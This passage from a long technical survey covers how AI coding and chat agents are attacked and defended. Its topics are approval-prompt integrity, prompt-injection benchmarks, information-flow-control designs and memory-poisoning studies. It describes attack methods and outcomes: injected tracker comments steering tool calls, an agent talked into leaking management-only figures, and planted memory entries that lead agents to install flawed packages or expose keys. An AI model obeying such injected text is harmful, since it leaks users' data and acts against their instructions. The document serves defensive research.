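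False alarms were also common. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it evaluated (31.9%), compared with 0.4% on Anthropic's internal traffic. Overall, the share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7% in bypass mode to 32.8% in auto mode. The study used one model, ran each request once and tested the April 2026 version of a classifier that Anthropic has since changed. It is good evidence that auto mode was weak on vague maintenance requests, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter that weakness.

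### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if the approval prompt is misleading. In many products, the agent writes the description that the user reads. If an injection has hijacked Ruth's assistant, the assistant could describe an email as a short thank-you note when it contains her private list of security flaws.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the missing property consent integrity and defines it by four conditions. A trusted program outside the agent must produce the description from the action itself. The description must include every fact relevant to security, such as where data will go or what the action will destroy. The agent must be unable to alter or answer the approval prompt. The approval must apply only to the exact action shown. A program can check this last condition by comparing a short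 fingerprint of the action at approval with that of the action about to run.

No program can meet the second condition for every command, because some commands run compiled code whose effects the program can't determine. Weng therefore proposes a weaker condition: the approval prompt marks an action as uninspectable if the program can't classify it. The user may not learn what the action does, but the prompt doesn't present it as safe.

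Weng's prototype shows that even this version can miss abuses and produce many warnings during normal use. On 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, it let 10.0% pass without a warning, all of them through programs on its list of trusted tools. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the program involved wasn't on the list. So many warnings would probably bring back approval fatigue. A longer list would reduce them but let more abuses through. The prototype also assumes that the agent can't bypass it or forge the prompt, but the protections needed to ensure this haven't been built.

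Checking that the executed call exactly matches the approved one may not be enough either. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes "stale consent", in which the same call has a different effect by the time it runs. For example, Ruth might approve an email to a mailing list, and someone could join the list before the harness sends it.

From the start, the effect can also differ from what the user expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had explicitly requested. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a report of its effects. With the report, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it. When told why its commands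 were blocked, the agent completed both tasks safely in another way.

Even a full description of one action can leave out what makes it harmful. If the assistant has read Ruth's list of security flaws, an email that mentions one of them may look like an ordinary reply to a bug report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the approval prompt quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action and recipient, and state what the action would do when combined with earlier steps, with links to the evidence. Ruth would then see her ban on emailing unfixed flaws next to the draft, and a note that the assistant had opened the private file earlier in the session.

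## How outside text directs tool calls, and how its influence can be tracked

The model chooses every tool call based on its whole context, so anyone who writes part of that context can try to use any permission the agent holds, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem. For example, an issue on Ruth's tracker can influence the assistant's file edits, test runs and emails. Injected text acts before Ruth reads an approval prompt, when the assistant chooses which email to propose.

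An injection can change which tool the agent calls or only the arguments it passes. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls these control-flow and data-flow manipulation, respectively. A comment on Ruth's tracker might get the assistant to edit the release settings, which has nothing to do with her request. Another comment might let the assistant answer the bug report, as Ruth asked, but make it send the email to a different address. The altered address is harder to notice because the email itself is expected.

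An injection that arrives early has more chances to work, because it stays in the context. Wen and colleagues measured the effect of timing on an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini. In tasks that needed four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first tool result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the tasks, since different tasks deliver the injection at different points. In three-call tasks, the rates for the first two results were much closer, at 40.3% and 35.0%.

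### Training a model to rank its instructions

One response is to train the model to resist injected instructions. In *StruQ* (2024), the application passes the prompt and the data as two separate inputs, modeled on the fix for SQL injection, and the model learns to follow only the instructions in the prompt. OpenAI's ranking of messages by role uses similar techniques but has more levels.

In both cases the model learns the separation from examples, and once training has ended, an attacker can try many wordings until one works. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds the ranking to the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. That may make the signal harder to override, but the model still has to learn to respect it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe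 such training methods as heuristic and say they can't provide deterministic guarantees.

### How often injections succeed now

Many researchers still use the 2024 benchmark AgentDojo, but its standard attacks no longer reveal much about recent models. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran its Slack attacks against four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, and no attack succeeded even with the security policies switched off. Both agent designs they tested kept outside text away from the main model, so the models alone may not explain the result. The paper also notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

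For a more demanding evaluation from July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex with 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, trying each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent | Success rate with added checks | Success rate without them |
|---|---|---|
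| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Claude Code's added checks were auto mode's classifier and a separate probe that scans tool results. If the probe detects an apparent injection, the harness adds a warning to the context before the model receives the result. Codex's added check was a mode called Auto-review. The checks reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. There were few successful attacks to prevent on the Claude models, which rarely followed the injections even without the checks.

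The comparison between the two companies is less reliable than it appears from the figures. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

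The zero also doesn't mean that injection is solved for Claude. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. An attacker who tuned them against the model in use would probably do better. Ten tries at one scenario also provide less evidence than tests of ten different scenarios. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, an attack could still work at least once in ten tries in about 4% of similar scenarios.

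Wen and colleagues write that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. The low rates for recent Claude models are evidence against this as a general rule.

GreyZone, the benchmark from Zhou and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, covers ten independently developed applications and 46 scenarios. It tests attack services, so it gives no success rates for agents. The paper describes two individual runs in detail, and in both a service called Promptfoo wrote the attacker's messages.

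In one run, the attacker posed as a collaborator on a code repository and asked Letta Code, a coding agent, to post an API key. The agent refused, but it agreed to test the key and report the result. The attacker then used the reported error as a pretext to ask for the full request header, which contained the key, but the key was still secret after ten messages.

The other run took place in Clawith, an office platform. An ordinary group member asked an agent called Morty for figures from a memo held by another agent and marked for management only. Morty refused the first three requests. In the fourth message, the member supplied a quotation and claimed that the project lead had approved. Morty accepted this without checking. After a fifth message, Morty asked the other agent for the figures without mentioning who wanted them, then posted them to the group.

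Two runs are too few to establish a rate, and both used GLM models rather than the ones Trajectory Labs tested. But the Clawith run does show that an agent's refusal may not hold if the attacker can keep talking. A rule that only managers may receive text from the memo would have blocked the post even after Morty believed the false approval.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control enforces rules of this kind by attaching a label to each value and checking the labels before each tool call. Tether's labels recorded how sensitive a file was. To deal with injection, labels must also record whether an outsider could have influenced the text.

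Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use two such labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the agent makes a value z from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ gives the label of a value, and ⊔ returns the less trusted of two labels, so the result is T only if both inputs are T. In the basic version, anything the model writes inherits the least trusted label in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context affected the output.

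Some calls, such as reading an issue, do no harm and always go ahead. A consequential call f needs

ℓ(f) = T, and ℓ(a) = T for every protected argument a

where ℓ(f) is the label of the context in which the model chose the call. The first condition stops outside text from choosing the action. The other stops it from supplying an argument that matters, such as the recipient of a payment.

Protecting secrecy requires a different label, which lists the people who may read a value. When two values are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. A message may be sent only if every recipient is on the list for its contents. In the Clawith case, the memo's list would have contained only managers, and the group had other members, so this rule would have blocked sending the memo to the group.

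### The assistant reads an issue

Suppose Ruth's harness treats her messages, the notes file and the repository as trusted, and all issues and emails as untrusted. She asks the assistant to fix the failing leap-year test and to summarise the related issue in the changelog. A stranger has written in a comment on that issue that the release settings must change too.

In the simplest design, the harness treats the whole context as untrusted once it adds the issue. It therefore blocks any change the assistant proposes to the release settings, which stops the attack. It also blocks the edit to the date module for the same reason, so the assistant can't complete Ruth's task.

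Costa and colleagues' design, FIDES, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the calls. The harness stores the issue in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to other tools. A second model with no tools, called a quarantined model, can read the variable and put its answer into a new one. The context stays trusted:

| Proposed call | Labels | Verdict |
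|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Choice trusted | Allow, and store the text in a variable |
| Edit the date module | Choice, path and new code trusted | Allow |
| Have the quarantined model summarise the issue | Choice trusted, issue untrusted | Allow, and store the summary in a variable |
| Add the summary to the changelog | Choice and path trusted, summary untrusted | Allow, because only the path is protected |
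| Edit a file whose name comes from the issue | Choice trusted, path untrusted | Refuse |

The stranger can still affect the summary, because the quarantined model might follow the comment and write something false, which would then go into the changelog. Ruth could protect the text argument as well, but then the assistant couldn't add a summary of any issue. Once the summary is in the changelog, it keeps its label only if the harness stores the label too.

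These rules also don't prevent mistakes that involve no outside text. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious by its amount alone and changed the password without reading the payment's hidden description. This broke no rule, because the agent had used only trusted data.

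### Four designs and their guarantees

CaMeL separates the two models more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model handles outside data without access to tools. The interpreter that carries out the plan tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every call. The stranger's comment can't add a step because the plan already exists when the comment arrives.

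CaMeL's interpreter runs a language modelled on Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, and recommends replacing the language with a small one designed for security.

FIDES lets the agent choose its next call as results arrive. The model can also open a variable, but its context is then treated as untrusted. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without checks. Hiding text in variables cut the number to 21, and enforcing the policy cut it to zero. The zero is largely due to the setup, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. In practice, someone has to assign those labels without knowing where the attack will be. The count also excludes attacks that only change the wording of a text, such as the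 summary in Ruth's changelog.

Wen and colleagues' AgentSys isolates outside text without labeling it. Before a tool runs, the main agent specifies which fields it needs, such as an error message and a date. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw result and returns those fields, so the raw text never enters the main context. If the worker proposes a call that would change something, another model compares the call with the user's request. If that model rejects the call, the system removes text that looks like an instruction and tries again, up to a set limit.

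This reduces how much outside text the main agent receives, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is harmless, because a field meant for a name can contain an instruction. Wen and colleagues call the returned values "schema-validated", but the main agent accepts any well-formed object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, even if its fields don't match the declaration. The model that reviews a worker's tool calls doesn't review the main agent's. An automated attacker that refined its wording over several attempts succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time on banking tasks.

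In language-based agent control, the agent acts by writing short programs, and the rules are part of the programming language. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova built a version in Haskell called Elba. A Haskell program's type specifies which effects it can have, such as writing a file. Elba checks the type before running the program and rejects any effect the developer hasn't allowed. If the program starts a sub-agent, the same or stricter rules apply to the sub-agent's programs.

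To control information flow, Elba uses an existing Haskell library that lowers a program's trust level as it reads outside data and blocks any later action that requires a higher level. A sub-agent can read an issue and return a sealed result, much like the quarantined model in FIDES, but the sub-agent can also keep using tools within the limits set by what it has read.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova tested the policies with a program that replaced a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's whenever the sub-agent read an injection. With the policies off, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies on, all 735 attacks failed on each of the four models. This is better evidence that the policies work than a test in which the model might ignore the attack.

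Rules about where data comes from can also prevent errors that no attacker caused. Elba can require every entry in a bibliography to come from a trusted database. An agent working under that rule produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks each system completed. The figures for CaMeL come from researchers who were testing their own systems against it.

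| System and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with the defence | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 30.0% | 63.5% |
| CaMeL, four recent models, Slack tasks only | 0% | 4 to 6 of 21 | 13 to 17 of 21 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 0% | 41.0% to 59.0%, by type of task | 70.0% to 98.8% |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Elba, four recent models, Slack tasks only | 0% | 8 to 10 of 21 | 14 to 18 of 21 |

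In the Slack-only tests, "without it" means the same system with its policies turned off. Those tests include only 21 ordinary tasks, so Elba's lead over CaMeL is uncertain for some models. Elba also took about three times as long to run.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent. Neither rerun supports this, and the Ajar measurements described earlier also showed a large performance loss. More capable models don't remove the problem, because the policy blocks the same calls whichever model proposes them. But such models can make better use of variables. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

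AgentSys avoids the loss by never refusing a call on the grounds that outside text influenced it. For the same reason, it can't rule out an injection that gets through a text field. It also used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. With isolation alone, without the reviewing model and the removal step, 2.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 56.1% of tasks.

### Tasks that depend on outside text

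The most serious objection to these designs is that users often want an agent to act on text that someone else wrote. Ruth may ask the assistant to do whatever the newest bug report requires, and the right tool call then depends on the report. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. FIDES lost the most on banking and Slack, about 46 percentage points each compared with an undefended agent.

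Costa and colleagues reply that the agent often needs only a little information. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list, and the policy can accept that answer even though it comes from untrusted text. Ruth's assistant could ask the quarantined model whether the report concerns leap years. A yes or no can't contain a new instruction, but it can be wrong. If the list of choices includes "forward the email", an attacker may still be able to make the model choose it.

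Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova let the agent act after reading outside text, but only with the privileges of whoever wrote it. An agent that has read a stranger's issue could then do only what that stranger could do, such as comment on the tracker. This deals with the confused deputy problem, but it doesn't help Ruth when she wants the issue to lead to a code change, because the stranger has no right to make one.

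The remaining option is to ask a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, acknowledge that such policies can cut task completion by up to 30%, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It gives the protected agent no human help, while the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved every step. They propose measuring

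TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human interventions) ÷ (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate, and k = 0 means the agent works entirely alone. An agent with labels needs to ask a person only when a call breaks the policy, not before every consequential action. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering TCR.

Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES and tells the model which labels and policies apply, so that it can plan around them. This reduced interventions by a further factor of up to 1.9 over FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each call that follows. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once, and the agent carries out all ten without asking again.

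The evaluation used tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request, so it measures how often the agent interrupts users but not how well they judge its requests. Endorsement also concentrates the risk in one decision. If Ruth endorses an issue with forty comments and overlooks one harmful sentence, the harness treats that sentence as trusted and can run every later call it influences without asking her again.

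## How injected text becomes a stored memory

Suppose Ruth's assistant reads the stranger's comment about the release settings, fixes the leap-year test and leaves the settings alone. At the end of the session, it writes in its notes file that the release settings have to change whenever the date module does. The next time Ruth starts the assistant, the harness loads that line in a user message, along with the lines Ruth wrote herself. The stranger's claim first reached the model as a tool result, but it now has a higher role, and the note doesn't record who made it.

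An injected instruction does harm through memory only if it gets through four stages: the agent or its memory system stores it, it survives later summarising and pruning, the harness loads it in a later session, and the model acts on it. Many published success rates cover only one or two of these stages.

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues describe the cycle with two functions:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

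c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

M(t) is everything in memory after session t, and τ(t) is the record of that session, including the user's request, the tool calls and their results. U is what the memory system does with that record, such as extracting facts, merging entries or deleting old ones. When the next session opens with a request x(t), the function ρ selects c(t), the stored text that the harness loads.

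The first equation covers both how an item enters memory and whether it survives, because every later session applies U again and may keep, reword or drop the item. Tool results are part of τ(t), so a stranger's text is an input to U even if the model ignored it during the session. In the second equation, ρ depends on the memory and the new request. It usually can't take an entry's author into account, because memory systems seldom record who wrote each entry.

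AgentPoison (2024), one of the first attacks on agent memory, placed records directly in the memory store and searched for trigger phrases that would make the agent retrieve them. MINJA (2025) needed no direct access to the store because it planted records through ordinary queries to the agent. InjecMEM (2026) needed only one interaction. It combined text that makes the record easy to retrieve with a command trained to keep working in long and varied contexts. Most newer studies assume a less privileged attacker, who never talks to the agent and controls only something it reads.

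### Four ways into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which agents write long-term memory:

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | That text |
| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads, if its system prompt tells it to save useful information | The model's view of what is useful |
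| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's view that the steps deserve a skill file |

The assistant saved the comment on Ruth's tracker to memory under the standing policy because it looked like a useful fact about the project. The comment contained no request to remember it.

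Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Two concern the model, which can mistake outside text for an instruction and can lose track of which source a claim came from. Two more concern prompts, where policies on what to save are vague and summarising prompts rarely include an instruction to treat outside text differently.

The other five weaknesses are in the agent's design. Once the agent decides to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is written to memory. Text from all sources shares one context. An outsider can supply a long document to trigger compaction while a planted claim is still in the context the model summarizes. Nobody inspects new skill files, and an agent that revises its own skills may build on a planted step. Most of these weaknesses would remain even if the model resisted every injected command.

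Dash and colleagues define six classes of attack and test them on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In the table, "Followed later" is the share of stored items that affected the agent's response in a second session.

| What the outside text contains | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed later | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
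| An order to save something once the user says yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| One claim repeated in several places, so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact or preference, with no order | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A made-up record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a task that the agent turns into a skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

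The last class doesn't apply to OpenClaw, which reportedly doesn't turn finished tasks into skills. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an end-to-end attack success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from their harnesses. Hermes has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw loads a memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

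Using one model makes this comparison cleaner, but the rates may not hold for other models. The test conditions were also artificial. A language model generated the 3,240 attack cases from templates. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the attacker's text arrived as a labelled block beside the user's request rather than through a tool call. The second session always opened with a question related to the planted item, which gave the attack a better chance than an unrelated question would have.

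The false facts and made-up records contain no command that a filter could detect. PromptArmor, the best of four injection detectors in the study, flagged 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns but only 43% of the others.

### How often models save false memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) varied the model in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of what they call sleeper memory poisoning. In this attack, a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user, which has no effect until a relevant conversation comes up. The attacker can't access the memory store and takes no part in the later conversation.

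Each of the 700 test cases paired a realistic document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory. In 500 cases, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as how to handle files. To find wording that worked across many documents, one language model proposed versions and another explained why they failed. The table shows the share of cases in which the false memory was in the store afterwards.

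| Model | Conversation, model saves | Actions, model saves | Conversation, separate manager saves | Actions, separate manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

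A separate manager that works from the finished conversation, as Mem0 does, saved fewer false memories, but for most models it still saved more than half of them.

The near-perfect scores against the GPT models depend on the optimised wording. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake customer review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on both models. On Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek, this simpler attack still planted 62% to 79% of the conversation memories when the model did its own saving. The rates also depend on the harness. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory less often when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in a harness modelled on Anthropic's or Google's.

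They also tried some attacks by hand on the companies' own websites. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the results show that real products are vulnerable but not how often a new attack would work. Sonnet, for example, stored the false memory in nearly every attempt here but rarely stored the action memories in the table.

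Coding agents seem harder to manipulate into changing their memory files than chat assistants. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files with outside content, and report in *Bad Memory* that such attacks "do not trivially succeed". They explored this informally and didn't measure a success rate, so their finding doesn't contradict the high figures for chat assistants. Chat assistants also routinely save facts about the user, while a coding agent has less reason to change a file of standing instructions because of something it read.

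An attacker may not need the model to save the injected text. Many developers copy instruction files from public repositories into their projects, along with any instructions an attacker has put in them. Gadgil and colleagues also describe an exploit by Cisco's researchers in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory files directly. Anthropic has since patched the vulnerability.

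### What survives in the store

MemoryDojo tests five memory systems on sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, with one task per session. In most of the tests, the attacker's text appears once, in a tool result during the first session. The memory system processes every session automatically, so the agent doesn't have to decide to save anything.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta and Memora each had some form of the ordinary attack text in memory after the first session in at least 97.9% of runs. Mem0 did in 60.8% of runs, probably because it keeps only the facts it extracts. These figures count exact copies, reworded versions and fragments, and a fragment may no longer contain a usable instruction.

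Injected text can also be stored where it has little effect. Graphiti stores whole sessions, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but none of the facts the search returned included it.

Later sessions can also copy the instruction. If an agent loads it and follows it, the record of that session may be saved as a new memory entry that contains the instruction. With optimised attack text in A-MEM, about half of the sessions that loaded the instruction loaded both an original entry and a later one. Deleting the original entry therefore may not remove the instruction.

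Gadgil and colleagues tested whether agents remove harmful lines they find in their notes files. They planted the lines directly in the files and ran three sessions in a row. The first and third sessions had a task that could trigger the attack, and the second had an unrelated one. The planted text was still there at the end of 96.7% of the sequences with Claude Opus 4.7, 86.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 73.3% with GPT-5.5 and 50.0% with GPT-5.2.

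Opus left the most text in place, including rules that it never obeyed. When it found a planted rule to recommend a certain credit card, it told the user that the rule looked like an injection, ignored it and offered to delete it. Offering first is sensible, since users wouldn't want an agent to delete their instructions without asking. But if the user doesn't answer, the next session loads the same rule, possibly with a model that is more likely to follow it.

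A preferences file contained a planted instruction to install an outdated package with known security flaws. GPT-5.2 didn't install the package, but it made the instruction more prominent by copying it into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads at the start of every session.

### When the harness loads it

The line in Ruth's notes file will load every time, because her harness loads the whole file. In a searchable store, an item loads only if a search selects it from everything else the agent remembers. The table shows how far the ordinary attack text got in MemoryDojo when all the tasks in a run came from one domain, such as banking or travel.

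| Memory system | Stored (share of runs) | Loaded (share of later tasks) | Acted on (share of later tasks) | Acted on at least once (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the systems stored the injected text almost equally often but loaded it at very different rates. A-MEM searches notes that may contain much of the original session. Memora follows links from a harmless fact to the session it came from, so it can load the attacker's text even when that text doesn't match the request.

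Whether a stored memory is loaded depends as much on the new request as on the system. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a separate model to select memories, it loaded the false memory in 90% to 98% of conversations on a related topic, compared with 3% to 18% of those on an unrelated one. An attacker who can guess what the user will ask about can word the false memory to resemble those requests.

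Some agents keep records of tasks that went well and imitate them when a similar task comes up. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, exploited this with false examples of past success. In the experiment, a data-analysis agent built with MetaGPT and running on GPT-4o read a documentation file and executed code in it. The code created a memory store with 100 ordinary records and 10 that presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as approved practice.

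The agent ran two searches for each request, one by shared words and one by similarity of meaning, and combined the top three results from each. A planted record therefore had to rank highly in only one of the two. Over twelve ordinary requests, the result was

planted records retrieved ÷ all records retrieved = 23 ÷ 48 = 47.9%

although planted records made up only 9% of the store. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent went on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but their measurements cover only what it retrieved. The attacker also supplied the 100 ordinary records and knew which file the agent would read, so the planted records faced weaker competition than they might in a store built up through real use.

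In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues tested that competition by filling the memory with about 48 earlier conversations before the attack, then running tasks from several domains. Compared with running the same tasks from an empty memory, this lowered the share of later tasks that loaded the attacker's text from 74% to 44% for Memora, from 70% to 38% for A-MEM and from 56% to 8% for Letta. A newly installed agent may therefore be easier to poison than one with a long history, at least if it relies on search. Even with the filled memory, attacks on Memora worked at least once in 45% of runs.

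### When the model acts on it

In MemoryDojo, loading the item usually didn't lead to harm. With the ordinary attack text, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the injected instruction in about 23% of the tasks that loaded it when using four of the memory systems, and in 14% when using Mem0.

Yang and colleagues raised these rates considerably by having another model revise the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. Letta loaded the revised text in 72% of tasks, up from 65%, and the model obeyed it in 64% of those tasks, up from 24%. The revised text was less effective on other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta loaded it in every later task, but the model acted on it in only 15% of them.

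Pulipaka and colleagues measured this stage in new conversations, after removing the original document. On related topics, a loaded memory influenced 42% to 85% of ordinary conversations, depending on the model, and 60% to 89% of tasks in which the assistant could take actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate for actions. It was good at refusing to save a false memory but much worse at questioning one already stored. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that such memories work because they look like useful background, so the model can follow them while apparently doing what the user asked.

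With all stages combined, attacks on related topics succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation cases and 3.0% to 66.0% of the action cases. The 3.0% is roughly what one would expect for Sonnet, given how seldom it stored the action memories. On unrelated topics, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against any model.

Gadgil and colleagues tested three harmful goals, each with its text in a different file. Every percentage in the table comes from ten trials.

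| Model | Add code that prints the user's private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models never added the code that exposed the key, but they usually installed the package. An instruction to install a specific version looks like ordinary project setup, and only someone who knows that version has a flaw has a reason to object. GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, but this isn't good evidence of caution, because it accepted the requirement and told the user to install it.

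Ten trials give only a rough estimate. A score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated Haiku's first test as part of a longer sequence, the rate was 60% instead of 80%. Each goal also had its own file, so the effect of the goal can't be separated from the effect of the file.

Once an agent has obeyed an injected instruction, it can become more likely to obey it again. In the longer sequence, the rate at which Haiku wrote the key-printing code rose from 60% in the first coding session to 100% in the last. By then the project contained a file with that code, and Haiku seems to have treated it as an established convention.

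*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) also starts from a contaminated memory. It evaluates twelve models in environments with working tools, and 104 of its 496 base tasks concern memory. In these tasks, a stored rule links a plausible phrase to a harmful operation, such as switching off a security plugin or exposing a key. The user then includes that phrase in an otherwise normal request.

The benchmark scores whether harm occurred separately from whether the agent recognised the attack. Across the benchmark, agents that avoided harm often hadn't noticed anything wrong, and recognition was especially poor when the attack came through stored state or a compromised skill. An agent that avoids harm without recognising the attack has no reason to warn the user, so the rule stays in memory for the next session. The test is severe because the user always says the trigger phrase, which a real user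 might never do.

### Why the success rates differ

These studies report rates from near zero to near 100%, largely because they start and stop at different points.

| Study | How the item gets into memory | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | The agent saves text it has read | Writing, then loading and acting together |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The assistant or a memory manager saves text from a document | Writing, loading and acting, separately and combined |
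| Yang and colleagues | The memory system processes each session automatically | All four stages |
| Gadgil and colleagues | The researchers put it there | Survival and acting |
| Srivastava and He | The agent runs the attacker's code | Loading |
| AgentCanary, by Li and colleagues | The researchers put it there | Acting |

A study that starts with the item already in memory leaves out the step of getting it stored, where many attacks fail. Sonnet takes harmful actions in 60% of cases measured from when the memory loads, but in only a few percent measured from when the assistant reads the document. The first figure is more useful to someone who already has a bad item in memory, and the second to someone deciding whether to let the assistant read strangers' documents.

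The choice of later tasks also has a large effect on the measured rates. Dash and colleagues followed each attack with a related question, and Pulipaka and colleagues did so in half of their cases. MemoryDojo instead continues with whatever task comes next in the run, which is closer to how people use an agent and probably explains part of why its rates are lower.

### The chance of harm over many sessions

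A low rate per session can still add up, because one stored item gets a new chance each time the agent starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stranger's claim has a probability of 0.4 of entering Ruth's notes file and surviving there. If it does, each later session has a probability of 0.15 of loading the line and obeying it. The probability of at least one success in n sessions is

P(n) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)

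The factor 0.85ⁿ is the probability that a stored item fails n times in a row.

| Later sessions | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 32% |
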